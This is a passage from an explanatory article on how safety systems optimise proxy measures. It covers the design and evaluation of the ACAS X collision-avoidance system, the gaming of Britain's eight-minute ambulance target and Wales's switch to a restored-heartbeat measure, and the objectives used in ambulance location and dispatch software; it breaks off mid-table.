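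A probabilistic model predicts what happens next, allowing for random vertical acceleration by the other aircraft and for a pilot who responds to an advisory either immediately or after a delay. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds on schedule can be less safe when real pilots do not.

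The designers then assign a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision and small penalties to issuing an advisory, reversing it (from climb to descend, for instance), and strengthening it (to a faster climb or descent).

*Dynamic programming* finds the policy with the lowest expected cost by working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass, when it is clear which states are near collisions. For each state one step earlier, the program adds the cost of each possible advisory to the average cost of the states that advisory might lead to, weighted by their probability. The lowest total becomes the cost of the state, and the program moves back another step. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The aircraft carries this table, which does not change in flight.

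### One decision, worked backwards

Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 1,000, an advisory costs 10, and another aircraft is approaching at the same height. In ten seconds it will be above (40% chance), below (40%) or still level (20%). The program first calculates the cost of each of these three situations. The probabilities of a near collision used here are invented.

| Other aircraft ten seconds later | Cost of no advisory | Cost of an advisory to move away | Cheaper choice |
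|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 10 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 11 | No advisory |
| Level | 20% × 1,000 = 200 | 10 + 2% × 1,000 = 30 | Advisory |
| Below | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 10 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 11 | No advisory |

Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 5, or 10. If telling the pilot to descend now leaves a 0.6% chance of a near collision, because the other aircraft may drift down too, the expected penalty is 10 + 6, or 16. The system therefore waits. The optimised logic also waits when two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues.

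Over 1,000 such encounters, waiting would lead to 8 near collisions and 200 alerts, compared with 6 near collisions and 1,000 alerts if the system always acted at once. If the penalty for an advisory were 1 instead of 10, the system would still wait but would then issue an advisory every time, leading to about 5 near collisions and 1,000 alerts. The weights therefore determine whether preventing about three near collisions is worth 800 more alerts.

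Sensors cannot determine the situation exactly, so ACAS X also weights the costs in the table by how likely each state is. If the other aircraft is 70% likely to be above and 30% likely to be level, the expected cost of issuing no advisory is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 200, or 63.5. The expected cost of advising a descent is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 30, or 16.7. The system would advise a descent even though issuing no advisory has the lower cost in the more likely state. It repeats this calculation every second.

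### Comparisons with TCAS II

Near collisions are too rare for engineers to compare the two systems on real flights alone, so they also use an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft move near each other. The main American model draws on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. The model generates a plausible starting situation, then moves both aircraft forward step by step. Engineers simulate millions of these encounters with each system and count the near mid-air collisions.

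*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results for a later version of ACAS X than the one Holland and colleagues tested. The NTSB also cites a summary of FAA studies. All these results compare ACAS X with TCAS II.

| Source | Risk of a near mid-air collision | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 47% lower | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% lower | 50% or 59% fewer (they give both figures) |
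| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 17% to 54% lower | 52% fewer |
| FAA studies cited by the NTSB | 20% improvement in safety | 65% fewer |

The safety gain looks smaller in the later results. On the main American encounter model, ACAS X had 59% less risk than TCAS in 2013 but only 20% less in 2018, with 174 near mid-air collisions per million encounters against 218 for TCAS. The 54% figure comes from a set of 100,000 encounters, while the largest set, with 75 million, gave 17%. The logic had changed since 2013, so these figures do not isolate one cause of the difference, but a reduction of about a fifth is the more cautious estimate.

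The alert figures come mainly from recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters around busy American airports in which TCAS had issued an alert. The recordings leave out encounters where only ACAS X would have issued one, which probably makes the figures too favorable to ACAS X.

The early version was clearly worse than TCAS in one type of operation, approaches to parallel runways. It issued 38% more alerts there because the developers had not included such approaches in the model they optimised. They later developed a separate table that pilots can apply to a chosen aircraft during these approaches.

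To check the simulations, crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two main rounds of flight tests, which revealed several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then led to changes in the traffic warnings and tracking software. The scripted tests could not prove the system safe, because crews can fly only a limited number of encounters and must keep their aircraft safely apart.

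### What is still a proxy

A near mid-air collision is itself a stand-in for a collision. It occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. The measure lets simulators treat each aircraft as a point. But it counts a direct hit the same as a 90-foot vertical miss, and doesn't count a 110-foot vertical miss. A design with 80 near mid-air collisions, 8% of them actual collisions, would score better than one with 100, 5% of them actual collisions, although it would cause 6.4 collisions instead of 5.

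Trust is harder to measure, so the developers count events that they expect to weaken it, such as needless alerts, reversals and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude. The simulated pilots in the tests by Lee and colleagues always obey a first instruction after five seconds, however many needless ones they have received. Simulations like these leave out any safety gained through greater trust and the danger that a pilot doesn't follow an instruction. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb.

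There is also no measured value for the harm a reversal does. Holland and colleagues describe how the team tuned the costs over 15 months and nine versions. After each round, the team compared the results with TCAS, looked for undesirable behaviour and adjusted the costs. They also examined hundreds of encounters by hand.

The first version of ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which turned that penalty into a constraint.

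Counting alerts caused another problem. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend when a milder instruction might have been enough. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that increased with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The ninth version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

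Human review worked well here because the team could see the bad behaviour in individual encounters and had TCAS as a baseline to improve on. Human review does not determine how many alerts are acceptable for each near collision prevented. Katz and colleagues describe methods for inferring that balance from the preferences of regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations, who may not agree.

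### Near collisions that remain

ACAS X cannot prevent every near collision and can cause some. In the 2013 results, for every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without a system, there would be 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. About 8 of those 15 would be *induced*, meaning the aircraft would have passed safely without the system's instruction. ACAS X still halved the rate of induced near collisions compared with TCAS.

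Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a prototype could fail. They started 100 simulated encounters from realistic situations that were likely to become dangerous. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, even though both aircraft had ACAS X, the sensors were free of noise and the pilots obeyed every instruction. These cases gave the developers specific failures to study, but 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately steered the encounters towards failure.

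### Blocked instructions near the ground

The five quantities in the table for vertical advice do not include height above the ground, so the table alone would give the same advice to descend at 300 feet as at 30,000. To account for height, the system adds penalties during flight that discourage descents at low altitude, and it blocks all avoidance instructions close to the ground.

TCAS II gives no such instructions below 1,100 feet when climbing or 900 feet when descending. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, currently has the same limits, so it would not have told the jet's crew to climb before the 2025 Washington collision. According to the NTSB, the limits date from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground triggered instructions in landing aircraft. Many transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limits have not changed. FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry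 seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts* gives the danger of evasive manoeuvres at low height as another reason for the limits. Better transponders would not remove that danger.

The NTSB simulated the Washington encounter with a limit of 300 feet for ACAS Xa. Caleb Wagner, who led the NTSB's work on aircraft systems, told the Board that this cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. Even with the present limits, ACAS Xa would have warned the jet's crew of traffic 8 seconds earlier than TCAS did. Simulating one encounter doesn't measure how many needless or dangerous instructions a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and require them on aircraft only if they proved safe. The NTSB later objected that the ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, would require a feasibility study but would not fully implement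 the NTSB's recommendations.

### Deployment

RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted ACAS Xa as the next standard in September 2018. When the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, no aircraft was using ACAS Xa in regular operation. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify for Europe, and European regulators recognised the standard only from March 2025. American rules do not require airlines to switch. Since March 2022 manufacturers have been unable to certify new TCAS designs in the United States, but they can keep making existing ones indefinitely. ACAS X therefore has no accident record in airline service to compare with the simulations.

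A helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is at an earlier stage of development. In the NTSB's simulations, fitting a developmental version to the helicopter cut the risk in the Washington encounter by more than half. The standards for ACAS Xr were still in draft in January 2026, and FlightGlobal reported that they could be ready by the third quarter of that year.

*US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (Noëth, 2026) reports that American lawmakers agreed in principle on a different requirement in November 2026. Aircraft equipped to broadcast their position would also have to carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts. ACAS X uses the same broadcasts, but a receiver and a traffic display do not give pilots instructions to climb or descend.

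## The eight-minute ambulance target in Britain

The designers of ACAS X could score near collisions directly because they simulated millions of encounters. Ambulance services exist to save lives, but British governments have judged them mainly by speed since 1974. The best-known measure was a target to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how the target developed. Under the 1974 standards, services outside the big cities had to reach half of all emergency calls within 8 minutes and 95% within 20, whatever was wrong with the patient. After a review in 1996, English services began sorting calls into category A (possibly life-threatening), category B (serious but not immediately life-threatening) and category C (neither). The eight-minute target covered only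 category A. England and Wales were supposed to meet it in 2001, Northern Ireland from 2005 and Scotland by 2007–08.

### Why eight minutes

The target rests on evidence about cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient dies without prompt treatment. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of Scottish patients in which 6% of those whom crews saw within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The study estimated that reaching them in eight minutes or five would have raised survival to between 8% and 10%. The Healthcare Commission, which inspected English health services, said that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people under 75 a year.

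Shorter waits are better, and nothing in this evidence marks eight minutes as a threshold. But as with the four-hour limit in hospitals, ambulance services got no credit under the target for shortening a wait that still missed it, such as cutting a rural wait from 14 minutes to 9. The Scottish researchers also saw advantages in giving defibrillators to firefighters, who have many more stations and could often arrive sooner.

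Most of the patients covered by the target were not in cardiac arrest. By 2015 England had renamed its call categories, and the eight-minute standard applied to Red 1 calls, about 3% of the total, and Red 2 calls, another 40% to 45%. The patients included people with severe chest pain, breathing difficulties or bleeding. *Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that faster ambulances save such patients. One British study of 12,319 people with apparently life-threatening emergencies found no difference in mortality when the response took longer than eight minutes. An American study found a benefit only when the response took less than four minutes. Dispatchers try hardest to reach the sickest people quickly, which could hide some benefit even in studies that adjust for how ill patients are.

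### Star ratings

England enforced the target by publishing an annual rating of zero to three stars for each ambulance service from 2002 to 2005. A service that reached fewer than 75% of category A calls in time received two penalty points. A service below 65% received six, enough for zero stars. Newspapers named the failing services, whose chief executives could lose their jobs.

| Standard | Role in the ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
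|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 95% of category A within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 25 of 31 |
| 95% of categories B and C within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31 (first half of year) |
| 75% of categories B and C within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

Services improved most on the standard that was hardest to meet and most likely to lose them their stars. Performance on less urgent calls, which had little or no effect on their star ratings, stayed flat or got worse.

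Wales and Scotland had the same target without star ratings, and both were still reaching fewer than 60% of category A calls in time in the mid-2000s. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure changes behaviour when it threatens the reputation of those who do badly. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which hospitals with publicised results made more effort to improve than hospitals that received their results privately.

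The comparison between countries is less controlled than the experiment. Auditors found that Wales's single ambulance service had old vehicles, inflexible shifts and poor management, although it spent more per person than rural English services. Scotland's deadline had not yet arrived. English managers also feared for their jobs, so the effect of public embarrassment alone is unclear.

### How much of the improvement was real

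The best-documented form of cheating is altering recorded times. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement plotted how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. The number should decline fairly smoothly as times get longer. In some services it jumped just before eight minutes and fell sharply just after, which suggested that staff had changed late times to meet the target. The inspectors used the pattern before eight minutes to predict the number of calls in the following minute, then checked whether the recorded number was too low. They found manual "corrections" in about a third of services. One service had spikes at every minute because staff rounded times, not because they cheated.

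After whistle-blowers came forward, a 2006 audit found that six of the 31 ambulance services had recorded response times inaccurately. In Wiltshire, auditors found that control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

Staff at many services alleged that colleagues also changed a call's category according to whether an ambulance could reach it in time. If a service reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls within eight minutes, moving 67 of the late calls to category B raises its score from 70% to 75%. The inspectors found hard evidence of the practice only once. But the 2006 audit found that some services had changed a call's urgency after the job was done, so the single proven case probably understates the problem.

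Ambulance services differed fivefold in the share of emergency calls they put in category A, and the variation persisted from 2001 to 2005. Its cause is less well established than the variation itself. Local managers could decide what counted as life-threatening, and they could disagree in good faith. Whatever the cause, two services that both reported reaching 75% of category A calls within eight minutes might have been counting very different groups of patients.

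The evidence that services moved ambulances from the countryside to towns is weaker, because it consists of allegations. Services did have an incentive to move them, since an ambulance in a town can reach more people within eight minutes, but the requirement to reach 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes limited how much they could do so. Hospitals' own target also delayed ambulance crews. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the four-hour limit for emergency departments, and a crew with a patient on board cannot answer another call.

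The defence of the target is that the cheating was too small to explain the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999, so it is very likely that some patients got an ambulance sooner. London's service had reached only about 40% of category A calls in time, but reached 75.1% after it improved its planning and management.

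The 6% estimate covers only altered times, not changes of category or differences in when services started the clock, which Bevan and Hamblin consider more troubling. They also lacked data on whether more patients survived. They suggested publishing how often crews restored a heartbeat after cardiac arrest. If response times improved and that rate did not, the discrepancy would have to be explained.

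### Sending vehicles before knowing the problem

The target also changed how control rooms sent ambulances, without any falsified records. Turner and colleagues report that in England before 2015, the clock for a Red 2 call started when the call handler finished assessing the patient, when the dispatcher assigned a vehicle or 60 seconds after someone answered, whichever came first. In the South Western service, handlers finished assessing only about 5% of Red 2 calls within a minute, so for nearly all the others the clock would start before anyone knew what the patient needed.

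Dispatchers therefore had good reason to send someone as soon as they had an address. They often sent several vehicles to one call and cancelled some on the way. A paramedic in a car or on a motorbike, or an approved volunteer, could stop the clock even if the patient then had to wait for an ambulance to hospital. Sending a first responder this way could help a patient in cardiac arrest, who needs a defibrillator before being taken to hospital. For a stroke patient, a car might improve the response time without getting the patient to hospital any sooner, and it was unavailable to other patients in the meantime.

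### Giving call handlers more time

NHS England's Ambulance Response Programme tested whether control rooms would use their vehicles better if they had longer to assess calls. Call handlers first asked three questions about consciousness and breathing, and a suspected cardiac arrest still got an immediate response. For other calls, they had up to 180 seconds before the response-time clock started. London and the South Western service began the trial in February 2015, and four more services joined in October.

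Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield compared those four with four English services that had not yet changed. They adjusted for season, the number of calls and the hours crews lost waiting at hospitals.

| Measure | Change relative to the comparison services |
|---|---|
| Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes of the clock starting | Up 6.6 percentage points |
| Median time from call to arrival, Red 1 and Red 2 | No change |
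| Time from call to arrival that 95% of Red 2 responses met | Down 167 seconds, then a further 8 seconds a week |
| Median time from call to arrival, Green 2 (less urgent) | Up 149 seconds |
| Ambulance-service vehicles assigned per call | Down 0.10 for Red 1, 0.06 for Red 2 and 0.12 for Green 2 |
| Share of calls that staff resolved by telephone | No change |

The 6.6-point rise overstates the improvement, because the trial also started the clock later. If an ambulance arrives nine and a half minutes after the call and the clock started after one minute, the response time is 8 minutes 30 seconds and misses the target. If the clock started after two and a half minutes, the same arrival counts as seven minutes and meets it. Turner and colleagues argue that the trial services gained no advantage from the later start, since they also waited longer before sending a vehicle. But the median time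 from call to arrival did not change, so the typical Red 2 patient got help no sooner, though the longest waits became shorter.

The reduction in wasted assignments is more convincing. Turner and colleagues multiplied it by the number of calls to estimate that the change could free 10,243 vehicles a week across England for other calls. These would not all become extra visits to patients, because the number of vehicles arriving per call fell much less than the number assigned. Much of the saving came from journeys that dispatchers would have cancelled anyway.

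The trial services reported no serious incidents linked to the extra time. In most services, a vehicle was on its way to about three-quarters of the most urgent calls and cardiac arrests before the full assessment began. After the South Western service also tried longer periods, the evaluation recommended a limit of 240 seconds.

Three services tested new categories in 2016. The first version had one category so large that it did little to help dispatchers set priorities. The second reserved the fastest response for 6% to 11% of calls, instead of nearly half. In all three services, 90% of those calls got a response within 13 minutes. No other service used comparable categories, so Turner and colleagues said they could not tell whether the new system was better or worse than the old one.

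England now measures average response times, so a crew that is already late still has a reason to hurry. This change has not solved the shortage of ambulances. In May 2026 the average response time for category 1 was 7 minutes 52 seconds, against a target of 7 minutes, according to the NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). The average for category 2, which contained about half of all incidents, was more than 29 minutes, against a target of 18.

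### Wales and the restored heartbeat

Wales was the last part of the United Kingdom to keep the eight-minute target, according to the Welsh Ambulance Service's *Shifting the Response Paradigm* (2026). A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, concluded that the existing targets were no longer fit for purpose. Health Business' *Wales to make changes to ambulance response* reports that a later review found no evidence that the old model led to better outcomes.

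On 1 July 2025 Wales split its most urgent category. Purple calls are for suspected cardiac or respiratory arrest, and red calls are for people at high risk of one, such as someone choking. A clinician screens the other calls from the old category to decide whether the patient needs an ambulance immediately. Miles (2025), then the Welsh health secretary, announced that the main measure for purple calls would be the percentage of people whose heartbeat returned after a cardiac arrest and continued until they reached hospital.

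The service also publishes how long it takes to recognise a cardiac arrest, start CPR instructions and get a defibrillator to the patient. In the first month, the median time for a call handler to start the instructions was 4 minutes 6 seconds, according to the Welsh Government's *NHS activity and performance summary* (2025). The old target did not measure this step, which can allow a caller to begin CPR long before the ambulance arrives.

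Wales still has a response-time standard for purple and red calls. It expects a median of six to eight minutes, with 90% of responses in under 20 minutes. A median of eight minutes means reaching half the calls within eight minutes, so the new standard is close to the rural standard of 1974, which required 50% within 8 minutes and 95% within 20. The main difference is that the 1974 standard applied to every emergency call, while purple and red calls made up about 16% of the total in June 2026, according to Welsh Government figures.

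### What the new measure could distort

A restored heartbeat is a much closer proxy for survival than arrival time, but it is still imperfect. A patient counts as a success even if their heart stops again an hour after they reach hospital or they never regain consciousness. A change in treatment could restart more hearts without more patients going home.

The measure also depends on whom crews try to save, because the Welsh Government calculates the rate only for patients whom someone attempted to resuscitate. Suppose crews attempt 250 resuscitations in a month and restore a heartbeat in 55 of them, a rate of 22%. If they stopped attempting 50 cases that had almost no chance, the same 55 successes would give a rate of 27.5%. Ending futile attempts may be right for those patients, but the rate would rise without crews saving any more lives. Something similar may have happened in New York,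 where the state published death rates after heart surgery. Bevan and Hamblin cite research finding that such reports gave providers an incentive to turn away difficult patients. Publishing the number of attempts next to the success rate would make such a change easier to notice.

A more immediate problem is that the monthly figures come from so few attempts that star ratings based on them would mostly reflect chance. The Welsh rate was 21.4% in July 2025, 27.4% in August, 20.4% in October and 22.5% in March 2026, according to reports by Nation.Cymru. With 250 attempts a month, each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so these changes may be due to chance. The Caerphilly Observer compares Gwent's 23.3% in February with 21.4% for the whole country. If Gwent accounts for 50 attempts, its margin is about 12 points.

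The measure excludes most patients, as purple calls made up about 2.7% of the total in June 2026. A service could do well on restored heartbeats by keeping ambulances free for cardiac arrests while people with other emergencies waited longer. In March, the median response to red calls was 9 minutes 25 seconds, outside the expected range, even though purple calls were within it.

People who fall are especially exposed, because falls are one of the two most common reasons for a 999 call in Wales but seldom involve a cardiac arrest. Newton (2026), in *Call for ambulance delay action after deaths of women who waited*, reports a coroner's concern about two women in north Wales who fell at home, waited between 17 and 24 hours for help, and later died. Present evidence does not justify blaming the new measure for these delays. Miles had already identified slow hospital handovers as a reason why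 ambulances were unavailable. But even waits this long would not change the restored-heartbeat rate.

The Welsh Ambulance Service commissioned an independent evaluation, with a baseline, interim reports and a final report. Edge Hill University won the contract and is working with Swansea University. The new system was to become permanent in August 2026 if the evaluation was successful, according to GVS's *Changes to ambulance response to focus on saving more lives*. But in August, the NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Emergency Ambulance Performance* (2026) gave November as the expected date for the initial report, which did not appear to be public by early December. The evaluation is difficult because all of Wales switched to the new system at once, the old response figures are not comparable with the new ones, and the service replaced its less urgent categories in December 2025,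 halfway through the trial year.

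## Ambulance placement and dispatch software

Ambulance services use software to plan where ambulances wait for calls, and sometimes to choose which one to send. Like the British targets, most planning models focus on *coverage*, the share of emergency calls that ambulances can reach within a fixed time. In *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007) treat coverage as a proxy for the number of patients who survive, and propose replacing it with a *survival function*, which gives the chance of survival for each response time.

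### The maximal covering problem

The standard coverage model is the *maximal covering location problem*, which Church and ReVelle published in 1974. It divides a region into small areas, where area *i* produces *d*ᵢ calls, and lists the possible station sites. The planner can afford *q* stations.

Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the planner opens site *j*, and 0 if not. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if an ambulance from site *j* can reach area *i* within the time limit, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the plan covers area *i*. The problem is then:

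maximise Σᵢ *d*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

subject to Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every area *i*, and Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ≤ *q*

The software opens at most *q* sites, chosen so that as many calls as possible come from areas within the limit. The first constraint ensures that it counts an area only if at least one open site is close enough.

This basic model assumes that every station always has a free ambulance, though real ambulances are busy 30% to 70% of the time. *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2017) describes a well-known extension in which every ambulance has the same probability *p* of being busy. If *k* ambulances are within reach of an area, its expected number of covered calls is *d*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵏ). If *p* is 40%, one ambulance covers 60% of the area's calls, two cover 84% and three cover 94%. The formula assumes that ambulances are busy independently, so it overestimates coverage when demand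 is high across the whole city.

### Counting survivors instead

In the survival version, the software also assigns each area to an open site. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if site *j* serves area *i*, let *t*ⱼᵢ be the travel time between them, and let *t*₀ be the delay before the ambulance sets off. With *s* as the survival function, the objective becomes:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢ *s*(*t*ⱼᵢ + *t*₀) *y*ᵢⱼ

Exactly one site serves each area, and the planner can still open only *q* sites. Each call now counts as the patient's chance of survival instead of as 1 or 0, so the total is the expected number of survivors.

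Erkut and colleagues show the difference with two towns 18 minutes apart, one with 10 calls and the other with 1. The model must place one station, and a call is covered if an ambulance can reach it within nine minutes. Only a station midway between the towns covers all 11 calls, so the coverage model puts it there, however unequal the towns' call numbers are.

They model survival as *e*⁻ᵗ, a deliberately extreme function under which almost nobody survives a nine-minute wait. The midway station then yields 11 × *e*⁻⁹, or about 0.0014 expected survivors. A station in the larger town reaches the 10 patients there at once, so all 10 survive, over 7,000 times as many.

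A more realistic curve appears in Palmer, Tuson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimisation of Heterogeneous Ambulance Fleet Allocations*. It gives the chance that a patient in cardiac arrest survives to leave hospital if help arrives after *t* minutes:

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.26 + 0.139*t*))

The table compares it with a curve from Ontario that Erkut and colleagues cite, and with coverage under an eight-minute limit.

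| Response time | Survival, Palmer and colleagues | Survival, Ontario | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 44% | 34% | 1 |
| 4 min | 31% | 15% | 1 |
| 8 min | 20% | 6% | 1 |
| 12 min | 13% | 2% | 0 |

Survival on the first curve falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point between 7 minutes 59 seconds and 8 minutes 1 second, while coverage falls from 1 to 0. Cutting the response time from eight minutes to four saves about one more patient in ten on either curve but does not increase coverage.

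With the first curve, the midway station yields 1.99 expected survivors and the station in the larger town yields 4.41. The survival model's choice is still better, but by a factor of 2.2 rather than 7,000. That choice lowers the chance of survival for the patient in the smaller town from 18% to 6%.

### Results in Edmonton

Erkut and colleagues then compared the objectives on data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 areas and 16 possible sites. For each objective, they found the best sites for every number of stations from 1 to 16 and used a queueing model to estimate how many patients would survive. Sites chosen for coverage had up to 7.7% fewer estimated survivors than sites chosen for survival, and sites chosen to minimise average distance had up to 23.5% fewer.

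Average distance does badly because it counts every minute equally. On the curve that Palmer and colleagues use, survival falls by 27 percentage points over the first ten minutes and by only 12 over the next ten. Software that minimises the average will still lengthen several short trips a little to shorten one very long trip a lot.

Under the coverage model, the expected number of survivors fell when the number of stations rose from eight to nine. This can happen when the software moves stations to bring distant areas just inside the limit. With 13 stations, the model covered the whole city, so it had no basis for placing a fourteenth.

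The advantage of the survival objective shrank as the models became more realistic. With six ambulances that were each busy 30% of the time, the simplest coverage model chose sites with 762 expected survivors, against 809 for the survival model. A coverage model that accounted for either random response times or busy ambulances also reached 809. Erkut and colleagues compared the most detailed versions of both models in 126 combinations of fleet size and workload. The survival model did better in 43, the coverage model in 32, and they tied in 51. The difference never exceeded 1.8%.

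When a model includes random delays, expected coverage declines gradually with distance, much as survival does, instead of dropping to zero at the time limit. For example, an area eight minutes away on average might have a 60% chance of an ambulance arriving within the limit, and an area ten minutes away a 40% chance. A service that has to keep its coverage target might therefore get most of the benefit of optimising for survival just by modelling delays properly.

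*Coverage, survivability or response time* (2016) is more favourable to the survival objective. In its simulations, maximising survival did better than the alternatives on both survival and coverage. Part of that result probably comes from simplifications in the models rather than from the objectives, because no plan could beat a coverage model on coverage if that model had found the plan with the best simulated coverage.

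Erkut and colleagues applied a cardiac-arrest curve to every urgent call, so the Edmonton totals are not a forecast of lives saved. The percentages are more useful, but they also depend on that assumption.

### Sending the closest ambulance

When a call comes in, most dispatchers send the *closest idle ambulance*, the available one that can arrive soonest. The review *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* describes this rule as intuitive and widespread among ambulance services and researchers. The rule gives the current patient the shortest wait but doesn't consider the next patient. Researchers showed in 1972 that it is not always the best rule (Jagtenberg, 2016).

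Suppose the limit is ten minutes and two ambulances are free. Ambulance A is 3 minutes from the patient and B is 9 minutes away. There is a 40% chance of another call soon from a district that A could reach in 5 minutes and B in 15. If both patients are in cardiac arrest, the curve from Palmer and colleagues gives these results:

| Ambulance sent first | Expected late arrivals | Expected survivors |
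|---|---|---|
| A (closest) | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| B | 0 | 0.29 |

Sending B minimises late arrivals, because nine minutes and three minutes both meet the time limit. To maximise survival, the dispatcher should send A unless the chance of the other call exceeds 82%.

Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, used a simulation of a large Dutch region to test a heuristic (a quick rule that doesn't guarantee the best answer) for reducing late arrivals. Compared with always sending the closest idle ambulance, it cut the share of late arrivals by 18% but raised the mean response time by 37%. In a service with 5% of arrivals late and a mean response time of 8 minutes, the same changes would reduce late arrivals to 4.1% and raise the mean to about 11 minutes.

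Jagtenberg and colleagues' result shows that the closest-idle rule is far from optimal for the target that most services use. It also shows a risk in using that target, since optimising it harder made the average wait longer. For this reason, they do not claim that services should prefer their heuristic in practice.

*Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* compares dispatch rules with a plan made with perfect knowledge of every future call. For a large Dutch provider, sending the closest idle ambulance produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as that plan. Another heuristic reduced the ratio to about 1.9. No dispatcher can know future calls, so even the best possible software would leave some of that gap.

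Services may also have less freedom than the models assume. First responders told Mukhopadhyay (*Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response*, 2023) that law and ethics can oblige them to send the closest unit to a critical incident, even if another choice would work better in the long run. Since they often cannot tell how serious an incident is, they apply the rule widely. Services can follow the rule and still plan ahead by moving idle ambulances between calls, so that one is more often nearby when a call comes in. Mukhopadhyay reports that this has improved response times in simulations.

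Optimisation need not conflict with that duty. In *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, the optimised policy passed over the nearest suitable ambulance for fewer than one in ten patients classed as high risk. It did so mostly for low-risk patients, for whom distance mattered less.

### Different patients, crews and vehicles

The closest ambulance may not have the right crew for the emergency. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2024) gives the example of a basic ambulance 10 minutes away and an advanced one 20 minutes away. Either can be the better choice, depending on the emergency.

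One ambulance dispatch program, tested on data from Rio de Janeiro, weights response time by type of emergency and adds a penalty when the crew's skills do not suit the patient. Suppose a basic ambulance is 10 minutes away and an advanced one is 20. In a cardiac arrest, each minute might add 4 points and sending the basic crew another 10. The basic ambulance then scores 50 and the advanced one 80, so the basic crew goes because its score is lower. For a patient who needs a drug that only the advanced crew carries, each minute might add 1 point and sending the basic crew 30. The scores become 40 and 20, so the advanced crew goes.

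The software also simulates possible future calls before it commits an ambulance, and it can make a less urgent call wait when few ambulances are free. It decides within seconds and outperformed several earlier methods on the Rio data. But Guigues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how response time and crew skills affect outcomes in many kinds of emergency. The weights for those cases are therefore judgements, and the comparison with other methods depends on them.

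Palmer and colleagues studied a mixed fleet in Jakarta, where the public ambulance service ran 81 ambulances and 13 motorbikes from 67 stations in October 2022. The motorbikes reach patients faster but cannot take them to hospital. The software allocates both kinds of vehicle to maximise the expected number of survivors, with a different survival function for each group of patients.

| Patients | Calls in the data | Assumed chance of survival |
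|---|---|---|
| Critical | 168 | The cardiac-arrest curve |
| Other emergencies | 23,784 | 100% within 15 minutes, otherwise 0% |
| Non-emergencies | 31,725 | 100% within 60 minutes, otherwise 0% |

Critical patients account for 0.3% of the calls, and every call has the same weight, so nearly all of the "survival" that the software maximises is coverage, the share of calls reached within a time limit. The software counts a non-emergency patient as surviving only if an ambulance arrives within 60 minutes, though nobody believes that missing this limit is fatal.

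Palmer and colleagues checked the optimised plan with a separate, more detailed simulation of the same fleet.

| Measure | Current plan | Optimised plan |
|---|---|---|
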